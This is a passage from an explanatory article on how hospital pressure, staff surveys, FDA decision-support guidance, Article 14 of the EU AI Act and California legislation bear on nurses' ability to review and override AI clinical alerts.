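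### What pressure does to checking

Pressure to comply can stop good objections and bad ones. Suppose a nurse goes through with only a share k of the rejections she would make if she were completely free. With the other letters as in the formula for error after checking,

error after checking = e − k(edc − (1 − e)fh).

If k is 1, this is the original formula. If k is 0, the nurse follows every AI recommendation, so the error rate equals the AI's. The table uses the invented nurses from the earlier example.

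| AI's error rate | Chance of rejecting right advice if free | Error rate if free | Error rate if she makes half of her rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 20.1% | about 25% |
| 8% | 0.1 | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| 8% | 0.2 | 10.3% | 9.2% |

Pressure to accept the advice halves the benefit of checking in the first two rows, but in the last row it prevents some of the harm that checking does. That is the best argument for a strict sepsis protocol, because discouraging refusals could save lives if the alerts are usually right and hesitant nurses are usually wrong.

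The calculation assumes that pressure stops good and bad objections equally. A nurse who can point to a catheter will probably win more arguments than one who can't explain her concern. But some of the most useful things nurses notice are hard to explain. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he can sometimes see that a patient is doing badly when the lab results and the monitor don't show it. A hospital that accepts only objections a nurse can support from the record loses information that the software also lacks.

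Hospitals can limit a nurse's freedom without forbidding overrides. Mitchell estimates that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one. A nurse can conclude that an alert is wrong, but she can't skip the assessment to stay with a sicker patient. Half would be a fairly good rate for this kind of warning, since about three-quarters of the warnings from the combined model in Wan and colleagues' study were false. Even so, each false alert takes the nurse's time away from other patients. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and monitors the tools.

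Time limits can have a similar effect. In CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former Kaiser nurses who worked on advice lines said managers routinely criticised nurses for calls longer than 15 minutes. One nurse wanted to comfort a woman who had just learned she was dying of cancer, but stopped for fear of being disciplined for going off script. Kaiser said it doesn't use average call time to assess performance. These complaints are about call length rather than overrides, but a nurse who doubts a script's advice needs time to ask more questions.

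### A survey of intended overrides in Romania

In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara about what might lead them to reject an alert. The hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for notes. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on it.

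The nurses read eight short scenarios and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or change the software's advice. In one, the software marked a stable patient as high-risk. Total scores could range from 8 to 40. Nurses with low alert fatigue, meaning they weren't worn down by frequent alerts, averaged 9.4, and those with high alert fatigue averaged 18.9. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 24, so even the nurses with high alert fatigue leaned towards following the advice, at least in hypothetical scenarios.

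Some of this relationship comes from how the researchers measured alert fatigue. Their questionnaire included the statement "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them". A nurse who agrees with it will naturally also say she would dismiss alerts in the scenarios. The survey therefore probably exaggerates the link, though the link may well be real.

More surprisingly, nurses in the survey who felt less psychological safety, the belief that team members can speak up without being punished, intended to override more. Hart's case suggests they would override less. Clej and colleagues suggest that overrides in such teams may become automatic or hidden. A nurse can close a pop-up without telling anyone, whereas refusing a charge nurse's order means an argument. If this is right, a ward could have a high override rate even though its nurses don't feel free to disagree openly.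 The survey can't establish whether feeling unsafe causes overrides, because it measured everything at one time.

The researchers also grouped the nurses by their answers about fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and team climate. They then compared the groups' attitudes to AI and labelled 27% of the nurses over-trusting, 41% balanced and 32% resistant. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least tired and distressed. Despite the label, nobody tested whether they followed wrong advice more often, and the hospital had no records of actual overrides to match with the answers.

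### What American nurses say about overriding AI

In August 2026, the market research firm Black Book Research asked 202 American nurses more directly about overriding AI, and only 38% felt safe doing so, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. If the nurses were a random sample, the true figure for American nurses would probably be between 31% and 45%. But TechTarget doesn't report how the firm found them, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

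Other answers in the same poll suggest why overriding might feel risky. 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said their hospitals used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. About half used workarounds to reduce alerts, which fits the idea of hidden overrides. A third were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake that could have hurt a patient but didn't. If they report fewer near misses, hospitals will find it harder to learn where the software fails.

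Fifty-five percent said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output. This could mean that the output is poor, that nurses are checking it carefully, or both. The figure doesn't measure how many errors they found.

Advisory Board (2024) reports on an older survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, in which 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions said they couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgement. A nurse who can't change a score may still be free to ignore it, but colleagues who look at the patient's record will see the software's score without her disagreement.

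Wells and Park (2026) wrote *AI Comes for Nursing* for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. A nurse in that position has reason to fear being blamed both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice.

The report draws on eight focus groups with only 16 nurses in total, and a workshop with about 60. All were members of National Nurses United, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). The union has campaigned against how hospitals use AI, but *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) notes that the union doesn't rule out AI that helps nurses. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't determine how common the nurses' experiences are. Their interviews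 can still reveal problems that survey designers wouldn't think to ask about.

The report includes a dispute over Timpani, scheduling software used by the hospital company HCA Healthcare. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his workplace could change the schedules it published. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override them, and that the opinions of 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the software's effects. Both accounts of the schedules could be true if leaders can change them but rarely do, or if the nurse doesn't know whom to ask. A hospital could settle such disputes by publishing how often staff ask for an override and how often they get one.

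At UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, nurses doubted a whole device rather than a single alert. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, told Scientific American that a chest sensor called BioButton sent vague alerts about changes in vital signs. Her union's contract allowed her to demand a formal discussion before the hospital introduced it, but she felt that managers treated nurses' questions as resistance to technology. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. That was close to what Beebe had observed, though the hospital didn't credit the nurses' complaints.

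### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A law passed in 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria, which come from section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

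1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

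In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA counted registered nurses and licensed practical nurses as health professionals, so the fourth criterion can depend on a nurse's review as well as a doctor's.

The FDA recognises that a clinician who has to act quickly may not be able to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion rather than the third. Software for time-critical decisions may therefore fail the test, although the guidance doesn't define "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the agency also considers how automated the software is.

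DocNotes (2026), a blog on medicine and technology, notes that software which detects sepsis from real-time data isn't exempt. The alert in Hart's case would therefore probably have fallen outside the exemption if it worked that way, but neither account of the case describes the software. Losing the exemption lets the FDA regulate the software as a device, but it doesn't give the nurse more time or the right to refuse.

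Working conditions can also make a decision urgent. A program that suggests care plans isn't normally meant for emergencies, and a nurse with a quiet hour could review its reasons, but one with eight patients and a full inbox might have only thirty seconds. The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do, so a product can qualify even if its users rarely have time to review its reasons.

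The guidance also allows for software that gives only one answer. The third criterion covers recommendations, which the FDA distinguishes from "a specific output or directive". In slides on the guidance, however, the agency describes a policy of enforcement discretion for software that gives a single clinically appropriate output, meaning that it doesn't plan to enforce the device rules against such software. Showing one option is reasonable when only one treatment makes sense, but that can depend on a fact that the software doesn't have. For example, if a patient's allergy is missing from the record, the software may show only a drug that she can't take.

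The fourth criterion requires only that the software make review possible. A developer doesn't have to prove that clinicians reject wrong recommendations when they see the basis for them, so a product could meet the criterion even if nurses almost never caught its mistakes. This is a large gap, given how often explanations failed to expose errors in the diagnosis experiments.

Demanding such proof from every product could also keep useful software off the market, because the exemption covers simple tools, such as programs that check for drug interactions, and each would need a trial. Publishers do not have to prove that nurses can find the errors in a textbook, but the comparison is weaker for software that gives advice about a particular patient, because a nurse may reasonably assume that the program has taken that patient's details into account. A compromise would be to require a test with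 planted errors only for exempt software whose mistakes could seriously hurt someone.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. It puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for emergency patient triage and many AI-based medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

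- understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and watch for faults
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law making this change had taken effect (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

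Article 14 goes further than the American test because it covers the power to reject advice as well as the ability to review it. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". A hospital that punished its overseers for rejecting bad advice would struggle to argue that it had given them authority.

But the Act doesn't require the overseer to be the nurse at the bedside. A hospital could choose the charge nurse or a doctor. If St. Rose had been in Europe and had chosen the charge nurse, the person with authority would have been the one who wanted to follow the protocol. Hart, who had seen the catheter, would still have had to persuade her.

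Whether Article 14 requires proof that oversight works depends partly on the meaning of "effectively". A strict regulator could argue that oversight which misses most errors isn't effective, and ask for evidence. Providers also have to test high-risk systems and assess the necessary oversight measures in their technical documents. However, the Act lists what overseers must be able to do without setting a minimum share of wrong recommendations they must catch or requiring providers to test users with wrong advice. A company might reasonably think that a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button are enough.

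The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of the rules. A nurse who has been warned that people tend to follow computers can still follow a wrong prediction, because the warning doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. It might also make her reject correct predictions more often.

Article 14 does specify how people must check one kind of AI. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by face recognition, at least two people generally have to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. An inspector can confirm that these checks took place, but that doesn't prove they catch mistakes. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for a sepsis warning or a recommended dose, and a second check could cause a dangerous delay in an emergency.

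### California's attempt to protect overrides

In 2026, California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that dealt directly with the pressure on nurses. Anyone using decision software would have received a notice that workers providing direct care may override it when their judgement, the standard of care or the law calls for it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill would also have banned employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her overriding the software or relying on it. A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

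Protecting both choices was sensible, because protecting only one would have pushed nurses towards it. But the word "solely" might have left a large gap. A manager could discipline a nurse for the extra time an override took, or for disobeying a supervisor, and say that the override wasn't the only reason. Hospitals, on the other hand, could worry that they couldn't act against a nurse who kept rejecting good alerts.

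Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September but praised its aims and asked lawmakers to try again, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He signed another bill, AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It mainly requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when they use AI, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). It also bans them from using AI alone to do clinical work that requires a licence.

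The new law may not change much at first. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which relays reporting by the Mercury News, reports that it is unclear whether the law bans anything hospitals now do. Spokespeople for the bill's author and for the California Nurses Association gave no examples. The California Hospital Association, which was neutral on the bill, agrees that clinicians should make the final decision, and Kaiser says its clinicians already do.

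Neither the federal exemption nor the duty to take reasonable steps requires proof that clinicians catch errors. A hospital could show that its steps work by counting how often nurses challenge an alert, how often a supervisor overrules them and who turns out to be right. The vetoed bill would have supported Hart's refusal to give the fluids, but he would still have needed a doctor to order the dopamine.
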